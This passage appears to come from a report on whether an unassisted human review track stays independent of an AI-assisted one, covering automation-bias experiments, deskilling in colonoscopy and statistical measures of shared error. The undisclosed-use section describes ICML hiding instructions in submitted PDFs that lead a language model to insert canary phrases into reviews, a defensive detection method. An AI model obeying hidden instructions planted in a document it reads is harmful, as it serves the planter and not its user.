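An office that trains new reviewers needs example cases with answers, and an AI system can supply the answers cheaply. In the hypothetical office, the system misses 42.5 of the 500 defective filings. If trainers used its verdicts as the answers, trainees would study those filings as examples of sound ones. If trainers instead took their examples of defects only from filings that the system had flagged and a lawyer had confirmed, every label would be right, but trainees would see none of the defects that the system misses, including 20 of the 50 hard ones. AI-written explanations also influence trainees, because they show them which parts of a file to look at.

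Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop receiving its help. Participants saw images of invented tissue samples, each with 2,500 cells in two colours, and diagnosed a made-up disease by judging which colour was more common. A simulated AI system labelled each sample as positive or negative. It mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and labelled all the others correctly. The table shows how often people misclassified the 40/60 samples in two of the experiments, both of which randomly assigned participants to groups.

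| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people: AI labels, then none | 35% | 18% |
| 99 people: no labels in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 98 people: AI labels, then none | 37% | 33% |
| 99 people: no labels, then AI labels | 7% | 37% |

People who had just stopped using the AI made its mistake three to five times as often as people who had not used it. Error rates on the samples that the AI labelled correctly stayed at 5% or below in every group, so the extra mistakes repeated the AI's error and did not reflect a general decline in accuracy. In the experiment where everyone worked under both conditions, people who started without the AI were no better protected against its mistake, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they saw its labels.

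The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never labelled. Both experiments included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so these samples had no right answer. In one experiment, people who had already worked with the AI put 58% of them in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 43% in the comparison group. In the other experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%.

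Inherited errors fall on the same cases that assisted reviewers get wrong. Suppose two reviewers separately judge a sample that the AI mislabels, one with the AI's labels and one without. At the rates in the last two rows of the table, both would be wrong about 2.6% of the time if the unassisted reviewer had never used the AI, and about 12% of the time if that reviewer had just stopped using it.

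Many participants noticed that the AI made mistakes (58% of its users in one experiment and 81% of all participants in the other), but the effect still occurred. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to return to careful judgement, or may have learned the AI's classification as if they had been taught it. The results for ambiguous samples support the second explanation, because people who had no rule for those samples tended to use the AI's. But the participants were online volunteers judging coloured cells, and the unassisted phase came directly after the assisted one, so the experiments do not show how long a professional reviewer would keep such a bias.

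Glickman and Sharot report a similar effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, from experiments with 1,401 people. Participants who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, and more so than participants who interacted with other people. One difference they mention is that AI judgements tend to be less noisy than human ones. A trainee can more easily pick up a mistake that a system makes every time than a colleague's mistakes if they differ each time.

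Warnings reduce the effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with different introductions to the AI. After the AI was removed, participants who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made the same mistake as the AI on 7% of the affected samples, compared with 13% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 19% for those who had read nothing about its accuracy. With 52 to 64 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. In a larger experiment, a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make errors cut the rate from about 28% to about 14%, but it made no clear difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples.

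An office could look for this effect by comparing reviewers trained before the AI system was introduced with those trained on its cases. If the newer reviewers had a higher coherence index on the same kinds of filing, that would suggest their training had passed on the system's mistakes.

### Working with AI on alternate days

Few offices can afford a separate staff who never use AI. It is cheaper for the same people to work with AI on some days and without it on others. Endoscopists at four Polish centres did this from late 2021, after adopting an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The date of the examination determined whether the system was on.

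*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

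The team could not randomise the period before the system arrived, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that other differences between the patients probably remain, and that the researchers do not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect what they found. The endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, so they may have missed mostly the less dangerous growths, but they found too few advanced ones to be sure.

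This result is evidence of lost skill or attention rather than copied errors, because with the system off there were no marks to follow or miss. An endoscopist who has got used to the marks may search less widely, and would then overlook polyps the system would have caught as well as those it would have missed. Zhou cites an earlier study by Troya and others in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such a system. Copied errors would instead be concentrated on the kinds of polyp the system tends to miss. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no record of what the system would have marked.

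Lost skill and copied errors damage a second review track in different ways. If the unassisted reviewers in the hypothetical office lost skill and their miss rates rose by a fifth on both ordinary and hard filings, they would miss 60 defects instead of 50, and joint misses would also rise by a fifth, from 9.25 to about 11. The office would see the problem in the unassisted track's own miss rate. If the reviewers copied errors instead, joint misses could rise even while that rate improved.

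A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in unassisted polyp detection after endoscopists had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced ones did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

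The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill may return once people stop using AI. If so, reviewers who alternate between tracks would be worse off than those who move to the unassisted track for good, because the alternating reviewers never stop using AI. The two studies also counted different findings and used different AI systems, so the contrast in their results may have other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill after AI exposure only in the Polish study, so evidence of lost skill is still limited.

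Alternating can also carry the AI's errors into unassisted review. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's mistake when they worked without it, and a reviewer who alternates makes that switch every few days. An office could compare reviewers' unassisted verdicts soon after a period of using AI with their verdicts after a long break from it. A higher miss rate soon after AI use on every kind of filing would suggest lost skill, whereas a higher rate only on the kinds the AI tends to miss would suggest copied errors.

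### Undisclosed use

A ban on AI keeps it out of the unassisted track only if reviewers obey. When ICML ran its no-AI policy beside a permissive one in 2026, the organisers tested for breaches. Agarwal and colleagues explain that each submitted paper contained an instruction, visible to a language model but not to a person reading the PDF, to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person checked every match.

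The organisers detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. Of these reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers. They put the chance of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001, so the count is very unlikely to be too high.

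The 795 detected reviews almost certainly understate how often reviewers used a model. The test catches reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste its output into the form. A reviewer who reads the model's assessment and then writes the review in their own words is not detected, but may have adopted the model's judgement entirely. The method was also public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, so careful reviewers could remove the instruction from the PDF. The test missed some careless use too, because models did not always follow the instruction. In the organisers' tests, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, the 795 detected reviews would imply a total of about 1,000 reviews with pasted model output.

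The 1% figure also understates how common breaches were within the no-AI track, because it is a share of all reviews, including those written outside that track. ICML's reviewers had unusually good reasons to comply. Everyone in the no-AI track had either asked for that policy or been willing to accept either one, and a breach could get reviewers' own papers rejected. A court clerk with four minutes per request may be more tempted to use AI.

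The organisers had concluded from a survey that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant" (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, 2025). Only 74 of the 500 reviewers they contacted had replied, and they warned that people may not answer such questions honestly. About 40% of respondents said that being unable to use language models for help with writing would hamper them, which suggests why a ban is hard to keep.

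Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call ICML's rule impossible to enforce. They also report that, on papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only at 0.15 with people's scores. The two AI reviewers gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people. A reviewer who secretly relies on AI may therefore lean towards the same verdicts as the AI in the assisted track, and towards approval, which would make both tracks more likely to miss the same error. Nobody knows the right scores for these papers, so the figures show that AI reviewers judge papers similarly, but don't prove that they make the same errors.

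ICML's count does not measure how many verdicts came from AI. Some of the 506 reviewers may have formed their own opinions and used a model only to write them up. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews.

In an office, signs of undisclosed AI use might include verdicts that arrive faster than anyone could read the file, or references to documents not in the file. Reviewers who record only a yes or no leave no text to examine. ICML also planned to compare the scores reviewers gave under its two policies, to correct for any systematic difference. The same comparison could help detect undisclosed use, because a gradually closing gap between the tracks may mean that people in the no-AI track have started using AI.

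### Material that both tracks use

Reviewers who obey a ban can still receive AI output. ICML's no-AI policy exempts inadvertent use of language models inside tools such as web search and spelling checkers. In a review office, AI output can also reach reviewers through an AI-written summary at the front of the file or a date that software extracted from a scanned contract. If the extracted date is wrong, a late filing can look timely to both tracks.

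A second check can miss every error when it shares material with the first. Rovai's *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software he helped to build that compares two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counts where they contradict each other. The software calculated seven counts in two ways, once directly from the source files and once by querying a database of linked records, and stopped with an error if any pair differed. All seven pairs agreed, but three of the counts were wrong. Both calculations found that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, while Rovai's best estimate is 220.

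The error came from misinterpreting a status code. In one catalogue, the code names the event that ended a phase of an object's flight. Both calculations imported the same list of codes meaning an object was gone and treated every other code as meaning it was still in orbit. Gemini 8's record in that catalogue ends when the spacecraft docked with another vehicle, while the second catalogue records its later landing, so both calculations counted a contradiction. Dockings and similar events accounted for 640 of the 932 cases.

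The two calculations used different programming languages and data structures, but both imported the same interpretation of the codes, so they could not differ on what a code meant. Teams that write separate programs from a shared specification can at least interpret it differently, as the teams in the Project on Diverse Software did. A third check returned 3,564 items, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts, but this was not independent confirmation because it counted the same records in the same database.

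Rovai found the mistake by reading the catalogue's documentation, but his first correction, 261, was also wrong. He had classed objects that exploded or collided as destroyed, but a file that the software never read listed 40 of them as still in orbit. Checking the original source is better than recalculating from the same list, but a person can misread the source too.

He then tested whether AI would write a better second check. He showed three Claude models the faulty code and asked 75 times for another way to calculate the count. In most requests he asked for an independent calculation or prohibited sharing code. Of the 75 programs, 72 gave 932 again. Supplying the catalogue's own definitions of the codes made little difference, since 29 of the 30 programs written with them also gave 932. Only one program in the test would have exposed the mistake. The models had seen the first calculation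 before they wrote the second, much as an FBI verifier used to see the first examiner's conclusion. The test covers one task and one company's models, and Rovai acknowledges that he benefits if the results are true.

A reviewer is better placed than those programs, because the original contract, which shows the right date, is usually in the file. But reviewers may not open it in a four-minute review. For filings where both tracks rely on the wrong date, the effect is the same as that of the outdated manual.

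Mistakes that come from shared material tend to match in detail. If two reviewers write down the same wrong date, they probably took it from the same place, whereas two who both overlook an expired deadline may each have been in a hurry. Mistakes from shared material should also disappear when a reviewer works only from the original documents. Rovai recommends listing every definition that two checks share and testing each against the source. An office could do the same for the summaries, extracted fields and search tools on its reviewers' screens.

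### How copying changes the joint miss rate

All of these influences may affect some cases and leave others alone. A simple model represents this with a single number, w, which is the share of cases on which the unassisted reviewer reaches the assisted track's verdict, for whatever reason. On all other cases, the tracks work separately as before. If the copied cases are a random selection, then

joint miss rate = (1 − w) × 1.85% + w × 5%

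unassisted miss rate = (1 − w) × 10% + w × 5%

The hypothetical office's joint miss rate was 1.85% with ordinary and hard filings. On a copied case, both tracks miss the defect whenever the assisted track does, which is 5% of the time.

Suppose w is 0.4. The unassisted track now misses 8% of defects instead of 10%, or 40 filings instead of 50, but joint misses rise from about 9 to about 16. An office that watched only the two miss rates would think its unassisted reviewers had improved, and if it multiplied the rates, it would estimate that joint misses had fallen from 2.5 to 2.

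An unassisted track loses its independence gradually, with no threshold at which it becomes dependent. Each additional tenth of cases it copies adds about 1.6 joint misses. If w is the share of cases copied, the track catches about 16 of the assisted track's 25 misses when w is 0, about 14 when it is 0.1, about 9 when it is 0.4 and none when it is 1. A second track that copies a few cases is therefore still useful.

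Which verdicts unassisted reviewers copy matters as much as how many. Someone who secretly consults AI probably does so on difficult filings. If unassisted reviewers copied the assisted track's verdict on all 50 hard defective filings and on none of the ordinary ones, they would be copying on only a tenth of the defective filings. Joint misses would still rise to about 16, the same as if they had copied on a random 40% of filings.

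The source of the copied verdict matters too. A reviewer who secretly uses the AI system sees its recommendation but not the assisted reviewer's decision, which may have corrected a mistake by the system. The table compares several possibilities, using the miss rates from earlier versions of the example.

| What the unassisted reviewers do | Defects they miss (of 500) | Of these, also missed by the assisted track |
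|---|---|---|
| Work separately | 50 | 9 |
| Lose skill, so that each miss rate rises by a fifth | 60 | 11 |
| Copy the AI system's verdict on a random 40% of filings | 47 | 13 |
| Reach the assisted track's verdict on a random 40% of filings | 40 | 16 |
| Reach the assisted track's verdict on hard filings only | 38.5 | 16 |
| Use the AI system on every filing and weigh its advice | 25 | 10 |

The last row is the earlier case of two assisted reviewers. If reviewers weigh the advice carefully, breaking the rule on every filing adds only about one joint miss, so the damage in this example comes from adopting verdicts without checking them. That result depends on the invented miss rates, and reviewers who hide their use of AI may not check its advice most carefully.

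Copying also makes the tracks disagree less often. With w at 0.4, they disagree on 40% fewer cases, so an adjudicator has fewer to resolve. An office could easily mistake this for a sign that both tracks had become more accurate.

### Whether reviewers can learn the AI's typical mistakes

Experience with AI might instead improve the unassisted track. Reviewers who have seen where a system goes wrong could check those places more carefully when they work alone. Suppose this lowered the unassisted reviewers' miss rate on hard filings from 55% to 35%. They would miss 40 defects in all, as many as reviewers who copy 40% of the assisted track's verdicts, but they would share only about 6 of those misses with the assisted track, compared with about 16 for the reviewers who copy. The unassisted miss rate is 8% in both cases, so an improvement in that rate doesn't show whether the second track has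 become more useful or much less useful.

The evidence for such learning is weak. Pedersen and colleagues expected endoscopists to keep their gains with AI after it was removed, but could not show that they did. In a three-year study they cite, by Okumura and others, endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved faster at unassisted examinations after AI arrived, while those with low rates did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the endoscopists may simply have gained experience over the three years. Both studies measured general skill at finding growths, and neither tested whether endoscopists became better at finding the ones that the AI overlooks.

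In one of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, 93% of participants who had read the general warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 82% of those who had not. In another, the warning limited the harm from the AI's support, but people who had both the warning and the support still made more errors than a group that never had the support.

These participants had little chance to learn, however. Vicente and Matute describe correcting people's answers only in the practice round, before the AI appeared. Many reviewers are in the same position, because an office seldom finds out that a filing it cleared was defective. A better test would show trainees the AI system's wrong verdicts beside the right answers, then measure how often they missed similar defects when working alone. An office that trained reviewers this way would have to repeat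 the training whenever it replaced the system, because the new one might make different mistakes.

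## Measuring shared errors when the right answers are known

An office can check whether its unassisted track still catches what the assisted track misses if it has cases with known right answers and both tracks' verdicts on each. For example, the hypothetical office can sort its 500 defective filings, 450 ordinary and 50 hard, into a two-by-two table by whether each track caught the defect.

| | Unassisted track catches | Unassisted track misses | Total |
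|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted track catches | 434.25 | 40.75 | 475 |
| Assisted track misses | 15.75 | 9.25 | 25 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Several common measures of shared error can be calculated from these counts. The last column of the next table gives the lowest and highest possible value of each measure when the two miss rates are fixed at 5% and 10%.

| Measure | In this example | If misses were independent | Possible range |
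|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 1.85% | 0.5% | 0 to 5% |
| Ratio to the independence prediction | 3.7 | 1 | 0 to 10 |
| Excess joint error | 1.35 points | 0 | −0.5 to 4.5 points |
| Phi | 0.21 | 0 | −0.08 to 0.69 |
| Unassisted track's accuracy on defects the assisted track missed | 63% | 90% | 0 to 100% |

Once an office knows the two miss rates, it can calculate any of these measures from any other, but each can mislead in a different way.

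### What each measure hides

The joint miss rate matters most to the people affected, because it is the share of defective filings that pass both tracks. It does not show why they pass. An office with two independent tracks that each missed 13.6% of defects would have the same 1.85% joint miss rate as the office in the example. It would need more accurate reviewers, whereas the office in the example needs reviewers with different weaknesses.

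The ratio depends heavily on how accurate the tracks are. Its ceiling is 10 here but would be only 2 if the unassisted track missed half of all defects. In the coding-agent experiment, Ron and colleagues found that the same 419 inputs made at least two versions fail in each of three programming languages, yet the ratio was 17.5 for Python, about 85 for Rust and 155 for Pascal. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 24 among the Python versions and only 2.7 among the Pascal versions, which were fewer and did not include the worst program. Two offices with different miss rates therefore cannot compare their ratios directly.

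An excess joint error of 1.35% across 500 filings is 6.75 additional joint misses. Shi and colleagues, who used this measure to study AI advice, show that each extra point of joint error removes a point from the cases where one reviewer could correct the other. In the example, the unassisted track catches 15.75 of the assisted track's misses, compared with 22.5 if the tracks were independent. But the maximum possible excess depends on the miss rates. An excess of 1.35 points is 30% of the maximum for miss rates of 5% and 10%, but would be negligible for two tracks that each missed 40% of defects, where the maximum is 24 points.

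Phi can reach only about 0.69 here, so 0.21 may look weaker than it is to a reader who assumes a maximum of 1. Phi is also undefined when either track makes no errors, which excludes the pairs an engineer would most like to use. Ron and colleagues could not calculate it for 615 of their 761 pairs of programs in different languages, because at least one program in each of those pairs never failed.

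The most direct measure of what the second track adds is the unassisted track's accuracy on the assisted track's misses. In the example, however, that measure is based on only 25 filings. If the unassisted track caught 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 82%.

### Why agreement can mislead

An office that does not know the right answers can still count how often its tracks agree, but high agreement is only weak evidence of either quality or copying. Suppose, as in the first version of the example, that the assisted track wrongly stops 300 sound filings and the unassisted track 400, independently of each other. If misses were independent too, the tracks would agree on 92.6% of all 10,000 filings. With 3.7 times as many joint misses, they agree on 92.7%.

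Two accurate reviewers often agree because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent AI models, each 90% accurate, will both be right on 81% of cases, so they agree on at least that many. On yes/no questions they also agree on the 1% that both get wrong.

To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency. It compares how often two reviewers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent:

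error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

On the 500 defective filings, the tracks are both right or both wrong 88.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 95% × 90% + 5% × 10%, or 86%. The observed rate is 2.7 points higher, which is 19% of the 14 points between 86% and 100%, so error consistency is 0.19. Error consistency equals phi when the two miss rates are the same. When they differ, both measures have a maximum below 1, which for error consistency is about 0.64 in this example.

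Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both named the object in the same pictures, which included line drawings, silhouettes and pictures given the texture of another object. People's errors coincided with other people's more often than chance predicts, and the networks' errors coincided with each other's even more. Error consistency between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with a borrowed texture. The researchers conclude that people and the networks probably used very different strategies. High consistency would not prove that their strategies were similar, because different strategies can fail on the same pictures.

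The formula is the same as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, but it compares whether the verdicts are right or wrong instead of the verdicts themselves. In the hypothetical office, kappa calculated from the tracks' verdicts on all filings is 0.51, and it would be 0.50 if misses were independent. The office would therefore learn almost nothing about joint misses from this kappa.

Error consistency calculated over all 10,000 filings would be only 0.02, which is just as uninformative. Sound filings outnumber defective ones 19 to 1, and the tracks' false alarms in this example are independent, so the false alarms hide the shared misses. An office should therefore measure misses on defective filings separately from false alarms on sound ones.

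Goel and colleagues identify two further weaknesses of error consistency. On questions with more than two answers, it treats two reviewers who are wrong in different ways as if they agreed. It also ignores how sure each reviewer was. A model that gives an answer a 51% probability and one that gives it 49% can reach opposite verdicts although they hardly differ. Goel and colleagues propose a measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), that uses probabilities instead of verdicts. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. CAPA then corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency.

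For plain yes/no verdicts, CAPA and error consistency are identical. CAPA would be useful to an office that asks reviewers how confident they are or which legal requirement a filing breaches.

Neither measure corrects for the difficulty of the filings. In the example, neither track has influenced the other, but error consistency is still 0.19 because both make more errors on the same 50 hard filings. The correction that statisticians call "chance" removes only the agreement that the two accuracy rates predict.

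### How many known defects an office needs

Suppose an office has 500 defects with known answers and finds 9 joint misses, when 2.5 would be expected if the tracks' misses were independent. Independent misses at those rates would produce 9 or more joint misses in about one of every 900 samples, so this is strong evidence of dependence. The formula that Ron and colleagues adopted from the 1986 experiment would give a chance nearer one in 50,000. It assumes that the count of joint failures follows a bell curve, which works for hundreds of failures but not for a handful.

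The evidence about the size of the excess is much weaker. A count of 9 is consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 per 500 defects, so the ratio could plausibly be between 1.6 and 6.8.

With 100 known defects, the tracks in the example would both miss 1.85 of them on average. About 45% of such samples would contain one joint miss or none, compared with 91% of samples from two independent tracks, so the office could easily overlook the dependence. The table shows how the chance of detecting the dependence grows with the sample size. Dependence counts as detected when independent tracks would produce that many joint misses less than 5% of the time.

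| Known defects | Expected joint misses if independent | Expected in this example | Joint misses needed | Chance of seeing that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 3 | 28% |
| 200 | 1 | 3.7 | 4 | 51% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 9.25 | 6 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 18.5 | 10 | 99% |

Weaker dependence takes far more data to detect. If joint misses were only twice as frequent as under independence, the office would need about 1,800 known defects for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. An audit in Los Angeles found serious defects in 4% of granted requests. At that rate, finding even 500 in the docket would mean checking about 12,500 requests.

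Researchers often overlook this uncertainty. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) reanalysed well-known comparisons between people and 52 image-recognition models. They repeatedly resampled the original cases with replacement to see how much the measure varied. The general gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models could have been due to chance. In their simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases, and wider when the reviewers were almost always right.

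Small samples also make accurate reviewers look more independent than they are. Error consistency is 0 if one reviewer makes no mistakes, however many the other makes. A track that misses 0.5% of defects has about a 61% chance of missing none in a sample of 100 defects. In that case, a score of 0 is not evidence that the tracks err independently, because one track made no errors that the other could share.

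Klein and colleagues advise choosing test cases on which people make about as many errors as correct decisions. They also prove that if two equally accurate reviewers answer independently except when one copies the other, error consistency equals the share of answers copied. Harder cases give more data, but in a review office they also change the result. If the hypothetical office tested only hard filings, phi would be zero, because the tracks' misses are independent among filings of the same difficulty. If half the test filings were hard, phi would be about 0.22 but the ratio would fall to 1.7, with the same reviewers.

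The office can use hard cases without this distortion by measuring each type separately and weighting the results by each type's share of the docket. In the example, both tracks miss 17.6% of the hard defects and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Weighting these rates by 10% and 90% recovers the joint miss rate of 1.85%. A sample of 100 hard and 100 ordinary defects would estimate that rate with about half the margin of error of 200 defects drawn at random. The method requires someone to sort the filings by difficulty without seeing the verdicts, and to know how common each type is.

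Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of cases separately for each reviewer, because people make more mistakes when they are tired. If both tracks received the test filings in the same order, they might share misses at the end of the list caused by tiredness rather than by the filings.

### Why testing cannot prove independence

Butler and Finelli showed how this problem worsens as errors become rarer. In one of their examples, a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true rate is a thousand times higher, once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failure, and an engineer might take this as proof of independence and claim far too high a reliability.

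They conclude that, for such systems, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". A test can reveal dependence severe enough to show up in a feasible sample, but finding none does not establish independence, because weaker dependence could produce the same result. Direct evidence about joint failures comes only from observing them, and engineers assume independence because they cannot observe enough of them.

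Reviewers who miss 5% or 10% of defects are far from this extreme, but they would move towards it as they improved. If the miss rates fell to 0.5% and 1%, independence would predict a joint miss rate of 0.005%. A phi of 0.21 would make the joint rate about 30 times higher, as calculated earlier. Even at that higher rate, a sample of 500 known defects would contain no joint miss nearly half the time.

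An office can estimate an upper limit on the joint miss rate without proving independence. If it finds no joint misses among 500 known defects, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. This limit may be good enough for a court that can tolerate a few defective judgments a year. But it is about 120 times the rate that independence predicts, so an office that multiplied its two miss rates would claim far more protection than its test had shown.

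### Separating copying from common difficulty

Two tracks can miss the same cases because those cases are hard or because the unassisted reviewers have picked up the AI system's mistakes, and even a large sample is not enough to tell which. To find out, an office can give the same cases to two groups of reviewers, one that has worked with the system and one that has never used AI. Reviewers in both groups judge every case alone and without AI output. The office also runs the AI system on the cases to see which ones the system gets wrong.

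The reviewers who have never used AI show how often people miss the cases the AI system misses because those cases are hard. If the reviewers exposed to AI miss them more often, but don't miss more of the cases the system gets right, they have probably taken on its mistakes. The next table applies this comparison to the 500 defective filings, of which the AI system alone misses 42.5.

| Reviewers, all working without AI output | Miss rate on defects the AI missed | Miss rate on defects the AI caught | Coherence index |
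|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed to AI | 29% | 8% | 0.20 |
| Exposed, and reach the AI's verdict on 40% of filings | 57% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Exposed, and have lost skill, so that each miss rate is a fifth higher | 34% | 10% | 0.24 |
| Exposed, and have learned to check hard filings more carefully | 19% | 7% | 0.12 |

The coherence index of 0.20 for reviewers who have never used AI comes entirely from hard filings. Only copying the AI both raises the miss rate where the AI is wrong and lowers it where the AI is right.

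This comparison needs less data than counting joint misses because it concentrates on cases the system gets wrong. To detect the difference between 29% and 57%, the office would need about 45 independent judgements per group on defects the AI missed. If the exposed reviewers copied the AI's verdict only 10% of the time, their miss rate on these defects would be 36%, and the office would need more than 600 judgements per group. It would need even more if a few people made most of the judgements, since each reviewer's habits affect all of their verdicts.

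The two groups may differ in ways unrelated to AI, such as experience. A less experienced group may lose more accuracy on hard cases than on easy ones, and the cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard. The office should therefore compare those cases with cases the AI got right but that people who have never used AI find equally difficult. If it has not yet introduced the system, it can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which new staff train with the AI and which without it.

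Data handling can also create a difference between groups. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one unassisted group at first had more than twice as many answers per question as the assisted groups. The researchers used the most common answer as each group's answer, so the group with more answers looked more accurate for that reason alone. On another set of questions, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, compared with 0.08% for one of the assisted groups. The researchers found and corrected both errors, either of which could have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

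### Matching the AI's wrong answers

It is hard to tell from a yes/no verdict where a mistake came from, because any two misses of the same defect look alike. If reviewers also record details, such as the date a debt expired or the requirement they think a filing breaches, the office can learn more by counting how often their wrong answers match the AI system's.

Kim and colleagues used this kind of measure to compare language models. Two models from Meta, one built on the other's text model, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers know of no public statement that the two are related. Such close agreement in wrong answers suggests a common origin more strongly than similar accuracy does.

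Random guessing among the wrong options is the baseline for those models, but it is a poor baseline for people, because some wrong answers are tempting. A reviewer who confuses the date of a contract with the date of the last payment makes a mistake that many others would make without AI. A better baseline is how often the wrong answers of people who have never used AI match the AI's. Suppose 10% of their wrong dates match the AI's, compared with 50% of the exposed reviewers' wrong dates. The same chance correction as before gives 40 points out of a possible 90, which suggests that about 44% of the exposed reviewers' wrong dates came from the AI.

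The most useful mistakes for this purpose are distinctive ones, which the AI system makes but people who have never used it seldom do. The miscount of 932 satellites is an example, since nobody would arrive at that number by an unrelated slip. The office should use one group of unexposed reviewers to identify distinctive mistakes and a different group for the comparison. If it used the same group for both, some of the mistakes it picked would be rare in that group only by luck, and the exposed reviewers would appear to copy the AI system more than they do.

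A match still does not show how the AI's mistake reached the reviewer. It may have come from training, from secret use of the AI or from a summary at the front of the file. A low match rate also does not rule out that a reviewer looked at the AI's verdict and wrote a different reason for it.

Evidence on whether difficulty explains shared errors is mixed even for AI models, which are far easier to test than people. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend. But in the study of AI agents judging their teammates, difficulty and accuracy predicted most of the shared error. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither included human reviewers.

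### Finding reviewers who have never used AI

The comparison depends on people who know the work and have not used AI for it, and they are becoming harder to find. Volunteers recruited online are a doubtful substitute because they may have used AI before, even if they work without it in the experiment. Shi and colleagues recruited their raters, including the unassisted ones, from a pool that the recruitment website Prolific lists as "AI taskers". The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but the other instructions the researchers checked did not mention web searches, and the researchers do not know how many raters went online.

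Retired reviewers are one possibility. They would need a refresher on the work, and their cases should predate any change in the law that they never applied. Reviewers in another region whose office has not adopted AI are another possibility, though differences in local rules could be mistaken for an effect of exposure to AI. Both groups may have used AI at home, so the office should ask them about it and treat their answers with caution.

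Old files may be the most practical source of test cases. An office can take filings that its staff decided before the AI system arrived, establish the right answers by audit, and run the system on them. Comparing the system's errors with the earlier reviewers' errors shows how often people without AI make the same mistakes. Current unassisted reviewers can judge the same files, with the old verdicts removed. The office needs to know whether the developer trained the system on those verdicts. If so, the system may have learned its mistakes from the earlier reviewers, and a shared error would not be evidence that people had copied the AI.

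If every reviewer in an office has been exposed to AI, the office can instead compare their mistakes with those of two AI systems, one they have used for years and one they have never seen. If reviewers make the mistakes peculiar to the first system more often than those peculiar to the second, on equally difficult questions, exposure is a likely cause. The test has to exclude mistakes that both systems make. There may be many of these, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answers.

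## Estimating shared errors when the right answers are unknown

In ordinary work, an office sees only the verdicts and doesn't know which filings are defective. With the false-alarm rates used earlier, the hypothetical office's two tracks disagree on about 731 of the 10,000 filings, both stop about 447, and both clear about 8,822. The 9 joint misses are among the 8,822, and the office can't tell them from the sound filings. A disagreement shows that one track is wrong, but nobody reopens a filing that both tracks cleared.

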